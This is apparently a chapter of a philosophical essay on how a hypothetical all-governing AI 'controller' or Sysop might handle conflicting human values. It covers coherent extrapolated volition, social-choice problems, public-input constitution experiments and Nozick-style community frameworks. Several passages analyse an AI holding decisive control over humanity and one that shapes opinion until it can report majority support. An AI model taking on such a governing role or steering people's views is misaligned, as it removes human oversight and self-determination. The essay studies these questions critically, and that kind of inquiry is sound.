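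## Whether the choice of values can be handed to the governed

A controller that has to choose between people's values could let the people it governs choose instead. It would supply no values of its own and would carry out whatever they decide, or what they would decide under better conditions. In the simplest version, the farmer and the villagers would vote on how to divide the river, and the controller would set the sluices to match.

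However, people sometimes vote based on false beliefs and regret the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) therefore proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky published it about two years after he stopped talking about the Sysop.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his *decision* without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his *volition*. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone:

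1. The AI begins with all the people alive at the time, and the programmers' wishes get no extra weight.
2. It estimates what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the killing out of his volition.
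3. It estimates how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms their values alone.
4. It looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many volitions without strong opposition. Wishes count for less if they contradict themselves, are hard to predict, or would make no sense to the person as they are now.
5. It acts where people's wishes cohere and leaves options open where they don't. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it shuts down safely.

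Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, though he gives no formula for weighing them. He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. If our distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

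Two days after drafting these rules about coherence, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the first version. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's volition could replace with a constitution, a different AI or with nothing.

### Why he left the choice to humanity

Yudkowsky thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to decide for everyone else. He also expected that some practices that now seem normal would horrify people in the future, as slavery horrifies people today. An AI with a fixed list of moral principles would preserve its authors' mistakes.

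In his most interesting argument, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to use its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and to include all of humanity. This advice works well between people who already doubt themselves. Someone who is certain that one scripture contains the whole truth has no reason to follow it, so Yudkowsky has to imagine terrorists who are unusually cautious about morality.

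CEV also doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might let anyone do whatever they liked with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Such a rule would permit Justin Corwin's experiment, and it would pass because it harmed none of the voters. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20%. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to add a bill of rights, because he thinks at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong.

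As a safeguard, he suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The programmers could switch the AI off before it became irrevocable, but they couldn't steer it. If it failed, he would allow them about three attempts with different starting points. But a judge needs some standard for rejecting an outcome, and programmers who can try three starting points have some influence over which one humanity gets.

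Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post, he denied that the programmers would impose their personal values. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that wanting an AI to follow a process that considers everyone's wants is still a want of your own, and that many people would see such an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into three fair shares does show that they value fairness, but isn't on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie. That is a good reply to the charge of selfishness, but the person cutting the pie has still decided that three people should get a share.

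### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the extrapolation would reach an answer, because an AI can predict only a range of possible futures, each with some probability, and there may be no single set of wishes that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had planned for the AI to stop in that case. Hibbard pointed out that stopping would not prevent somebody else from building a worse AI. If the controller already ran the river, stopping would also leave the sluices where it had last set them.

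Hibbard also asked what would guide the AI while it was learning. It would have to become extremely capable before it could work out what humanity wants, and he thought that such learning depends on rewards, which already express values.

Two of Hibbard's other objections are weaker. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces, yet he expected CEV to recognise when people would scream. Hibbard thought this inconsistent, since any intelligent machine could tell a person from a drawing. But an AI might know the difference and still make drawings if its training had given it a goal that drawings satisfied. Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of aiming at a "final" state of humanity, although Yudkowsky hoped that people would eventually grow wise enough to replace the extrapolation with direct votes.

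Hibbard, however, preferred dealing with people continuously, and he was right that this differs from forecasting their wishes. Yudkowsky agrees when it comes to ordinary life. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky makes an exception for CEV because he hopes an AI could extrapolate far more reliably than a politician. Even so, he says that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. At most, a rule based on CEV would have people's hypothetical consent.

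### Fair principles for people who disagree

A controller could look for rules that people can accept now, instead of predicting where their values would end up. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that even if someone discovered the true morality, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Building that morality into a powerful AI would still impose it on people who rejected it. He therefore asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly, and suggests three ways.

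The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Gabriel points out that rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give an AI more guidance but have less support. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found five common principles, including transparency and fairness. But the meaning of those principles varied between guidelines, and few of the guidelines came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

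Gabriel's second way uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gained from AI and those who lost.

The third is to combine people's views, preferably through discussion and voting. Unlike the veil of ignorance, a vote can produce a result that people actually endorse. But somebody has to decide where the vote takes place and whether individuals or states take part. Gabriel concedes that this raises "the prospect of regress", since people may also want to vote on the voting procedure.

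### Who votes on who votes

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into *standing* (whose values count), *measurement* (how the AI learns those values), and *aggregation* (how it combines them). He argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because it needs a procedure before it can ask which procedure people want. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that AI alignment research often relies implicitly on combining people's values.

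The method used to measure people's values can completely change the result. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which a later gain is worth more than an immediate one, to infinity, at which a later gain is worth nothing. The controller might save the river's water for next year or use it all now, depending on how it questioned people. Measuring what they would think after long reflection might not help. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children.

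Combining people's values is difficult even apart from Arrow's theorem. One person may refuse to accept pollution at any price, and another may refuse any limit on what they do with their land. The controller can't weigh these refusals against each other if it treats both as infinitely strong, but treating them as finite misrepresents both people.

Standing is the hardest of the three to settle by voting. Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that the great democratic philosophers had neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Robert Goodin explained in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a vote can't answer this question because nobody can hold the vote until they know who the voters are.

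Suppose 100 people vote on a rule, and it passes by 52 to 48. Before it takes effect, one of its opponents makes five copies of himself, who all share his opinion. If the copies can vote, the rule fails by 52 to 53. The community could first vote on whether to admit the copies, but if everyone votes for whichever answer helps their side, the result depends on who takes part:

| Who votes on admitting the copies | For | Against | What happens to the rule |
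|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 48 | 52 | It passes, 52 to 48 |
| All 105 | 53 | 52 | It fails, 52 to 53 |

Each electorate confirms its own membership. The controller might give the man and his copies one vote between them. That seems sensible on the first day, when they are nearly identical. After twenty years they might have different families and opinions, but each would still have only a sixth of a vote.

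Goodin's answer was to include everyone whose interests a decision might affect. Since who might be affected depends on which decisions people might make, he concluded that in principle almost everyone everywhere should have a vote. On this view the copies should vote too, which rewards whoever makes the most copies. Baum sees the same dilemma for AI systems, which people could copy in enormous numbers. He thinks excluding them merely because they would win the vote would resemble apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

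CEV starts with living human beings and lets them admit others later, such as chimpanzees. Women in many countries won the vote in a similar way, when all-male electorates agreed to it. But those left out have to rely on the goodwill of those already included.

Baum (2024) imagines two countries in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. One builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, while the other builds weapons and kills the first country's population. The AI then follows the killers' values, as designed. To treat this as cheating, the AI's designers need a standard that doesn't come from the survivors' values. Baum also argues that because colonisers killed so many Indigenous people, a count of living people's values now underrepresents Indigenous values.

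### Whether a procedure needs less agreement

Because of the regress, every procedure begins with a choice that no vote has approved, but some starting points may still be better than others. Several philosophers defend democracy by appealing to values thinner than a conception of the good, meaning that people with very different ideals can share them.

Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice often still need to act together, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's opinion equal weight. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), stressed that an equal say lets people see for themselves that their society treats them as equals. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), thought that fairness alone could not explain why we should vote, because a coin toss also treats everyone's opinions equally,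 since it ignores them all. He argued that a procedure must also tend to make better decisions than chance would, and that people with a wide range of reasonable views must be able to accept that it does.

The farmer and the villagers could both want an equal say, whatever they think of the river. They could also change the decision later, which they couldn't do if the programmers had fixed it. That makes voting a better starting point than one person's moral code. But voting would still impose political equality on a community that believes priests should rule.

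Majority rule is harder to defend when one group is always outvoted. Suppose 60 farmers and 40 villagers vote on 20 disputes about the river, and everyone always votes with their own group. The villagers lose all 20, although each of them had as many votes as each farmer. Christiano accepts that a majority's authority weakens when the same people always lose, and that it ends when the majority takes away others' basic liberties or their vote. Waldron is more sceptical of limits on majorities, because people disagree about rights too, and judges who overrule a legislature settle their own disagreements by majority vote.

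The controller could instead draw one voter at random for each dispute and do what that person wants. The villagers would then win eight disputes out of 20 on average, and their chance of losing all 20 would be 0.6^20, or about 0.004%. This is fairer for disputes over boat moorings, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether the villagers may have drinking water. The controller would therefore need to keep some matters out of the draw, and somebody would have to decide which ones.

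Being able to revise decisions helps only if the losers are still around to reopen them. A majority can reverse a tax next year, but it can't undo the flooding of a valley or the end of a language. The democratic defence is therefore stronger for a controller that makes decisions expire and keeps irreversible ones rare.

### Experiments in public input

Companies have begun to ask the public how their AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The organisers asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution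 overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public constitution did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The organisers left out statements that groups of participants disagreed about, such as those on whether AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A controller would have to settle such disputes.

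The participants also had no power to make Anthropic use their constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a company that writes its own AI's principles is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft the constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations, and that the law require developers to train every advanced model used in the jurisdiction on that constitution. He thinks this would make the general principles more open to challenge, though people might still be unable to tell how an AI reached a particular decision.

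In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. The system then drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one that did best under a voting rule. After the members criticised it, the system wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show the system would beat professionals.

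In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked AI responses to contentious requests. Their rankings mostly agreed with the company's published rules for its models. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some of the changes the rankings suggested but not others. Like the earlier experiments, the survey shows that large numbers of people can give useful advice on an AI's values. But in each case the organisers decided whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

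### Managing disagreement without ending it

CEV relies on people's wishes cohering once they know more and think better. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues doubt that rational people would converge on one morality even under ideal conditions. They point out that societies have usually lived with deep disagreement by developing conventions and institutions that keep it from turning into conflict. They want AI systems that follow the norms of their setting, that communities can adapt, that keep adjusting as norms change, and that answer to many overlapping authorities.

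This approach fits the river case better than searching for the villagers' and farmers' shared volition. They might never agree on whether the river is sacred, but they could agree on fishing seasons and on a council to hear complaints. The approach helps less when two authorities give incompatible orders about the same sluice, because institutions then need a rule about which one prevails. If there is a controller, it would have to enforce that rule.

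*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, including Leibo, 2026) takes the argument further. It argues that researchers should spend less effort on working out what humans want and more on finding arrangements that can last when people, institutions and AIs all adapt to one another. In one example, rival AIs make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although every system does its own job perfectly.

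Trivedi and colleagues also argue that cooperation needs legitimacy, because people resist or withdraw from arrangements they no longer accept. That gives most AI systems a practical reason to keep the public's support, though a controller with complete direct control would not have it.

### When the controller shapes what people want

Handing the choice to the governed also assumes that their wishes are their own. Trivedi and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail without anyone intending it. Radiologists who train with an AI learn to notice what it detects, so they tend to confirm its suggestions, and the AI then learns from their confirmations.

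A controller's policies could work the same way. Suppose it divides the river equally, 60% of people object, and each year one in twenty of the remaining objectors gets used to the arrangement. After four years, 60% × 0.95^4, or about 49%, still object, and the controller can truthfully report that most people support it. If it had started by giving the village everything, and people had adapted at the same rate, it could have reported majority support for that instead.

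Some influence on opinion is more direct. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards its side.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined an extreme case in which one generation had enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would value. He called the few people who used this power the "conditioners". He compared two ways of raising the young, that of old birds, which teach young birds to fly and so pass on something they themselves live by, and that of a poultry-keeper, who shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that rule over others could avoid tyranny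 only if the rulers and the ruled both answered to an objective moral law.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Lewis's book, finds much of its argument sloppy but takes the worry seriously. He notes that CEV's programmers look rather like Lewis's conditioners. Even if everyone alive took part in a fair vote on the values that guide the future, they would be a tiny minority of the people who lived under the result. CEV would move the influence from a few programmers to the present generation, but later generations would still have no say.

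Carlsmith thinks Lewis has a point if an objective moral law exists, because people who stopped believing in it might lose sight of it while shaping everyone else. But the difference between teaching and conditioning doesn't seem to depend on such a law. A teacher can give a pupil reasons, let her hear the other side and accept that she may disagree. A controller could do the same for the governed, and its influence would then be easier to defend than if it chose what they read to produce a particular vote.

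Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. CEV would predict what people will value, but its own actions would help determine those values, and in 2004 he was still trying to keep the calculation from becoming circular. He also thought that an AI running CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, so that they would go on developing their own philosophies. Silence would limit its influence on their opinions, but it would also leave them unable to check how it had reached its conclusions.

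The controller could instead follow the wishes people had before it took power. It could not have influenced those wishes, but people born centuries later would be governed by the wishes of people who had long since died. If it updated its record as people's wishes changed, it would need to tell how much of the change it had caused. The best evidence would come from comparing the people under its rules with similar people under different rules, but a controller that governed everyone by the same rules would have nobody to compare them with.

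## Whether separate communities can live by their own rules

A controller could keep the peace between communities and let each one choose its own morality. The farmers could form a community where anyone may buy and sell anything, while the villagers could live under priests who ban trade on holy days. People could resolve many disputes about how to live by moving to a community whose rules they preferred. The controller would then seem to need only a few rules of its own.

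### Nozick's framework for utopia

The third part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contains the best-known version of this proposal. Earlier in the book, he argues for a *minimal state*, which does little more than enforce contracts and protect people from force, theft and fraud. He admits in the preface that such a state might seem "pale and unexciting", so he tries to show that it has something in common with utopia.

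Nozick used a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world you like, including the people in it, and it will exist. But those people can also imagine worlds, and they will leave yours if they prefer one of their own. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving or creating a world takes no resources or effort in this model. Nozick called a world *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, adds that you may not imagine people who will love your world whatever it is like.

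Nozick connected this model with an idea from mathematical economics called the *core*. An arrangement is in the core if no group of members could do better by setting up on their own. This limits what a member of a stable community can receive. If everything the community produces can be shared out, then

a member's share ≤ what the community produces with her − what the others could produce without her.

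Suppose three healthy people can produce 30 units of food, and 32 if a seriously ill woman joins them. She can get at most the 2 units she adds. If she needs 5 to live, the others will have more food without her. They may still want her to stay because they love her, and Nozick's model takes account of whatever people care about. But a right to leave can also hurt weak people, because it lets the strong leave them behind.

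In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick doubted that any single community could be best for people as different as Moses, Picasso and Hugh Hefner. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his argument that even if one ideal pattern for society existed, nobody would be likely to design it in advance, because human relationships are so complex. He therefore wanted the minimal state to serve as a framework in which people could try out all kinds of communities. These would not have to be libertarian, and could abolish private property or make everyone pray, as long as their members had joined voluntarily.

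Stability is a poor test of whether a real community is good for its members. Bader points out that people may stay only because moving is expensive. A ruler could also make his community stable by killing everyone who was dissatisfied or brainwashing them into wanting to stay. Nozick's definition of a stable community doesn't rule out either method, so he has to rely on the account of rights in the rest of his book.

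But under that account, a community may use force to hold a person to a contract she signed to remain in it. Bader argues that the case for the framework requires that she be free to leave, because once she would rather live elsewhere, her community is no longer a utopia for her, whatever she signed. A controller could not enforce both her contract and her right to leave.

### Two archipelagos

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, defended a more permissive version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, each under its own authority. His main concern was liberty of conscience. He argued that people should not have to live in a way they believe is wrong, so they must be free to form and leave communities. He did not think the communities had to respect freedom or equality internally. In *Cultural Toleration* (1997),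 he accepted that a tolerant society might include communities that kept children illiterate, forced them into arranged marriages and denied them conventional medicine. A controller that followed his view would probably let the Jehovah's Witness refuse her son's transfusion.

Kukathas would not have wanted a controller, though. He wanted to spread power among many authorities, partly because he distrusted any state that claimed to know what justice requires of everyone.

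Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives the centre much more to do. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines that a wizard discovers an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives found one community and believers in unregulated markets found another. People trying to lose weight found a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff lounge. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, which keeps these powers:

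- It runs a joint army that stops any community from invading another.
- It stops spillovers, such as carbon emissions that would harm other communities.
- It stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and destroys any city that tries to hold them.
- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and every child must take a class about the other communities.
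- It collects taxes, including extra ones from people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander says that UniGov does "very very little". It leaves most of daily life alone, but its list of tasks would be ambitious for most governments.

### Communities inside a Sysop

Yudkowsky briefly considered a similar arrangement in *Creating Friendly AI*. Communities would run on top of the Sysop as "Sysop skins", much as several virtual operating systems can run on one computer. Each skin could have its own rules about what people might do. He doubted this would happen, because it didn't seem strange enough to be a real future.

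The skins would all share one limit. If someone built a skin that let them create and abuse another sentient being, the Sysop would step in. This was Yudkowsky's answer to the danger of a "hell polis", a society whose strong defences would let it torture its own members undisturbed. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who rejected advanced technology, he thought the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence there to stop anyone from making an AI capable of suffering and tormenting it on a home computer.

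Moving between skins would be easy, since nobody would have to travel. But residents would be less independent than Kukathas's islanders, because the Sysop could change the rules underlying any skin.

### The rules that remain

All of these versions need answers to five questions: what counts as an attack, which spillovers are acceptable, who gets which territory, who may leave, and how communities may treat children. Leaving a question to the communities is also an answer, and it favours whoever has power inside them.

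A ban on attack is the easiest rule to defend, but it still frustrates some people. Nozick distinguished people content to live their own way from *missionaries*, who want to persuade others, and *imperialists*, who are willing to force them. Bader argues that the framework treats imperialists fairly, because two imperialist communities can't both rule the world, but each can live by its own principles at home. Preferences about one's own community are the ones everyone can satisfy together, at least in principle, so a world that is best for each person has to exclude conquest.

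This is a good argument for people who want a world that is best for each person. It won't persuade an imperialist who thinks that false worship sends people to hell, and that saving them matters more than what they prefer. Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia*, complained that the communities would see the minimal state as forcing its ideals on them. Bader largely concedes the point. People can choose their community but not the framework around it, and any framework imposes its ideals on those who would prefer a different one.

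Spillovers raise harder questions, because separate communities can share a river. If the farmers' community is upstream, its dam still lowers the water in the village. Suppose a factory would make each of 600 people upstream better off by 5 units and each of 100 people downstream worse off by 20. The total gain would be 3,000 units and the total loss 2,000. A controller that maximised total welfare would allow the factory, but one that banned every harmful spillover would not. The communities can't settle this by each following its own morality, because the disagreement is between them.

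Territory is easy to allocate in Alexander's story because there are always more empty islands. A controller that governed the whole Solar System would have to divide it and decide what happened when a community split. If a third of the villagers rejected the priests, would they get a third of the village, some land elsewhere, or nothing? Nozick wanted the framework to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, but Bader points out that the argument for the framework doesn't establish who owns those assets.

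Two of Alexander's rules conflict when applied to children. A community may refuse to let in televisions, books and broadcasts, but it has to let in UniGov's teacher. This puts the child's interest in knowing about the outside world above the community's wish to control what its members hear. That ranking is reasonable, but Kukathas and many of the parents would reject it.

Nozick thought that any legitimacy a state's coercive power had must come from moral prohibitions that are permissible to enforce, so he did not claim that a state could do without moral judgements. In *Invariances* (2001), he still held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's lives and choices, and must leave higher ideals up to them. His framework is therefore best understood as a minimal morality that applies to everyone and leaves room for fuller moralities within it.

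### Children who know nothing else

These proposals depend mainly on the right to leave, because a harsh rule is easier to accept if anyone who hates it can go. Alexander tests this right with the example of a couple who start a conservative Christian community and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Once she decides to leave, she can walk into a UniGov embassy and fly out for free. But a younger child may not know that she can leave, or may think it would be wicked, so Alexander adds the compulsory class. Nozick also thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and saw that some communities would object.

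Susan Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the right to leave a community is least useful to those who need it most. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn from childhood that their role is to serve others. By the time they could leave, they may have children to care for and no way to earn a living. Okin also asked why a woman should have to give up her community to be treated fairly. The legal philosopher Leslie Green calls people in this position *internal minorities*. A group may win protection from the majority around it and then mistreat its own members.

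Kukathas replied with the example of Fatima, a Muslim fisherman's wife in a Malaysian village. She has never seriously considered another life and would have trouble starting one, but she accepts the life she has. He did not think she was unfree merely because she had never examined her life. He also warned that outsiders who try to rescue people like her can do great harm. Australian authorities, for example, took many Aboriginal children from their families during the twentieth century, often claiming it was for the children's good.

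The warning is a strong one when applied to real governments. A controller might make fewer mistakes than Australia's officials did, but it could repeat any mistake in every community at once. Fatima's case is less convincing as a defence of keeping people ignorant. Telling her about other lives would do her little harm if she would still choose her village afterwards. If she would leave, her present acceptance depends partly on not having been told about them.

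A single class may not be enough. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The Amish argued that high school would draw the children away from their faith, and that farm work would prepare them better for Amish life. But farm work prepared them much less well than high school for any other life. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should keep important options available until the children can choose for themselves.

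No upbringing can keep every option open, because a child has limited time for farming, prayer, physics and the violin. A controller that guaranteed children the ability to leave their community would therefore have to decide how much mathematics an Amish girl needs, even if her community thought she needed none.

### What leaving costs

An adult who knows about other communities may still stay in their own because leaving would mean losing too much. Suppose a woman's life in her community is worth 40 to her and life elsewhere would be worth 70, but by leaving she would lose family, friends and income worth 50. She would end up with only 20, so she stays. A low number of departures therefore doesn't prove that a community's members are content.

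Alexander hopes that the threat of departures will stop communities from oppressing people. In this example the threat does little, because the community could make her life there much worse, down to a value of 20, before she had a reason to leave. If the controller covered half her costs, leaving would give her 45, and the community would have to treat her better or lose her. How well the right to leave protects people depends on who pays the costs of leaving, and Alexander's tax on some people who move would raise those costs.

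Alexander himself has doubts about how many people would use the right to leave. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and many say they will move to Canada if an election goes badly. But hardly anyone moves for political reasons, because people have homes, jobs and families where they are.

Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), distinguished three kinds of cost of leaving a group. *Intrinsic* costs are part of what leaving means, such as losing the sacraments when you leave the Catholic Church. *Associative* costs come from things that others have a right to do, as when old friends stop visiting. *External* costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, such as getting your employer to sack you. Barry thought that a state should protect people from external costs. It can't do much about the other two without forcing priests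 to give communion or old friends to keep visiting.

When a community owns everything its members live on, it is hard to decide what those who leave are owed. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a Hutterite colony in Manitoba that had expelled members who joined another church. Hutterites hold their property in common, and the expelled men asked for a share of what they had helped to build. The Court decided that they were entitled to nothing. A ruling for the men would have made leaving easier, but the colony might have had to sell land to pay everyone who left.

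Kukathas argued that people are still free to leave a community even if they would lose a great deal by leaving, just as an executive is free to resign even if it means losing a huge bonus. But the executive can afford to resign, while a Hutterite with no money, no qualifications and six children may have no realistic way of supporting them outside the community. Although both can be called free to leave, the controller would still have to decide whether to help the Hutterite.

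A departure can also harm those who stay. Bader describes a community that would collapse without one particular member. If a village of 40 people depends on its only doctor and she wants to leave, forcing her to stay might let the other 39 live exactly as they wish. A controller that decided by adding up everyone's satisfaction might stop her from leaving. One that let her go would put her freedom above the community's survival. Most liberals would want that, but not every community shares their view.

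### A dissenter whom nobody will admit

Leaving also requires somewhere to go. Communities that are allowed to choose their own rules will usually want to choose their members too, and some people will be unwelcome everywhere. These might include a man who has served a sentence for murder, or an ill woman who needs more food than she can produce.

Kukathas argued in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that the freedom to leave a community means little unless a wider society is willing to take people in. Alexander's answer is a capital, run by UniGov, that admits anyone and is supposed to be a neutral option for people who don't want any particular way of life. But the capital would still need laws about marriage, drugs, noise and blasphemy. UniGov could leave these subjects to the communities elsewhere, but in the capital it would have to write a complete set of rules, and residents might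 have nowhere else to live.

Under Yudkowsky's division of the Solar System, every person would own a share of matter, so an outcast could live on his own share without anyone's permission. He might be very lonely, since the controller could not make anyone visit him, but no community could starve him into obedience. This works only because the controller has already imposed a rule that gives each person a share, whether or not a community thinks they deserve one.

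### "Including this one"

Someone could object that all of these frameworks still put one set of rules beneath everything. Yudkowsky lists claims that would favour many independent civilisations, and one of them is a sweeping version of this objection: "It is morally unacceptable to implement any one underlying moral rule, including this one".

A governing AI would contradict the claim that no single rule may govern everyone if it imposed that claim by force. If it divided humanity into separate civilisations and stopped any of them from taking over the others, its ban on takeovers would itself be a single rule that governs everyone.

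However, the claim is consistent if the AI treats it as a limit on its own conduct, just as a pacifist can refuse to fight without going to war against everyone who does. The AI would then impose no rules, not even a rule that there must be many civilisations. It would do nothing if one civilisation conquered the rest, or if one of many AIs turned out to be an aggressor. This position therefore would not guarantee the independent civilisations that the claim was supposed to support.

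An AI that could stop a hell polis but left it alone would also be making a moral decision, that not imposing a rule mattered more than saving the victims. Yudkowsky ranked these considerations differently. When Jim Fehlinger asked about people escaping from a failing Sysop, Yudkowsky accepted the risk that torture and child abuse would return to the universe if they left, but only because everyone would otherwise have died. He didn't suggest that independence alone would justify that risk.

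The AI could give up its power for good. It would then no longer be a controller, and later conflicts between civilisations would not be its to settle. But its last decision would still have determined a great deal, including where the borders lay and who was on each side of them when it left. If it kept the ability to come back, each day it stayed away would be another decision to let the stronger party win.

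The same list includes a more modest reason for separate civilisations, which is that it is unsafe to depend on just one. This reason doesn't undermine itself when applied to itself, and evidence can count for or against it. Suppose that any set of rules has a 30% chance of turning out to be terrible. If everyone lives under one set, there is a 30% chance that everyone suffers. If ten civilisations of equal size choose independently, the chance that all ten end up with terrible rules is 0.3^10, or about 0.0006%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The average share of people living under terrible rules is 30% either way.

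Separation therefore makes a total disaster much less likely but some disaster almost certain. An AI that chose separation for this reason would have to judge the risk of everyone suffering at once to be worse than the near certainty of some people suffering. It could improve the average outcome by letting people move from terrible civilisations to better ones. But the rulers of a terrible civilisation would be among the least likely to let people go, so the AI would have to enforce a right to leave in every civilisation, including those where people rejected that right.

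## Whether the rules can reach beyond direct control

People who move from one community to another stay within the controller's power, but people who leave the Solar System might not. Whether its rules would still reach them depends on what "reach" means, and there are three possibilities:

- *Scope*: the rule covers them, so they break it if they do what it forbids.
- *Enforceability*: someone can stop them from breaking the rule, or punish them for it.
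- *Influence*: the rule changes what they do.

These can come apart:

| Case | Scope | Enforceability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals and gets away for good | Yes | No | No |
| A castaway keeps the Sabbath alone on an island | Yes | No | Yes |
| A navy could force its country's catch limits on foreign boats at sea, but doesn't | No | Yes | No |
| Turkey adopts most of the Swiss civil code in 1926 | No | No | Yes |

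The example of the thief comes from the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). Kelsen separates a law's *validity*, which is its binding force, from its *efficacy*, which is whether people obey it or officials apply it. A ban on theft stays valid for the thief who escapes and for the judge who ought to punish him but can't.

A controller that only operates sluices has no rules of this kind, so the farmer would break no rule by damming a river in another solar system. A controller's rules can cover people it can't stop only if the middle claim is true of it, meaning that it tells people how they ought to act.

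### Corwin's starship

Yudkowsky told Justin Corwin that the Sysop could enforce its rules without chasing him, because Corwin's starship would itself be SysopMatter and could not be used to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky allowed that an unmodified human body could probably be free of SysopMatter without danger.

That leaves a small gap, because someone with an ordinary body could land, walk away from the ship and chip an axe out of the local rock. After many generations, his descendants might build computers without ever using a tool from the Solar System. Yudkowsky could reply that SysopMatter would have spread across the planet long before then. That may be right, but it only concerns whether someone could stop them, and gives them no reason to obey if nobody could.

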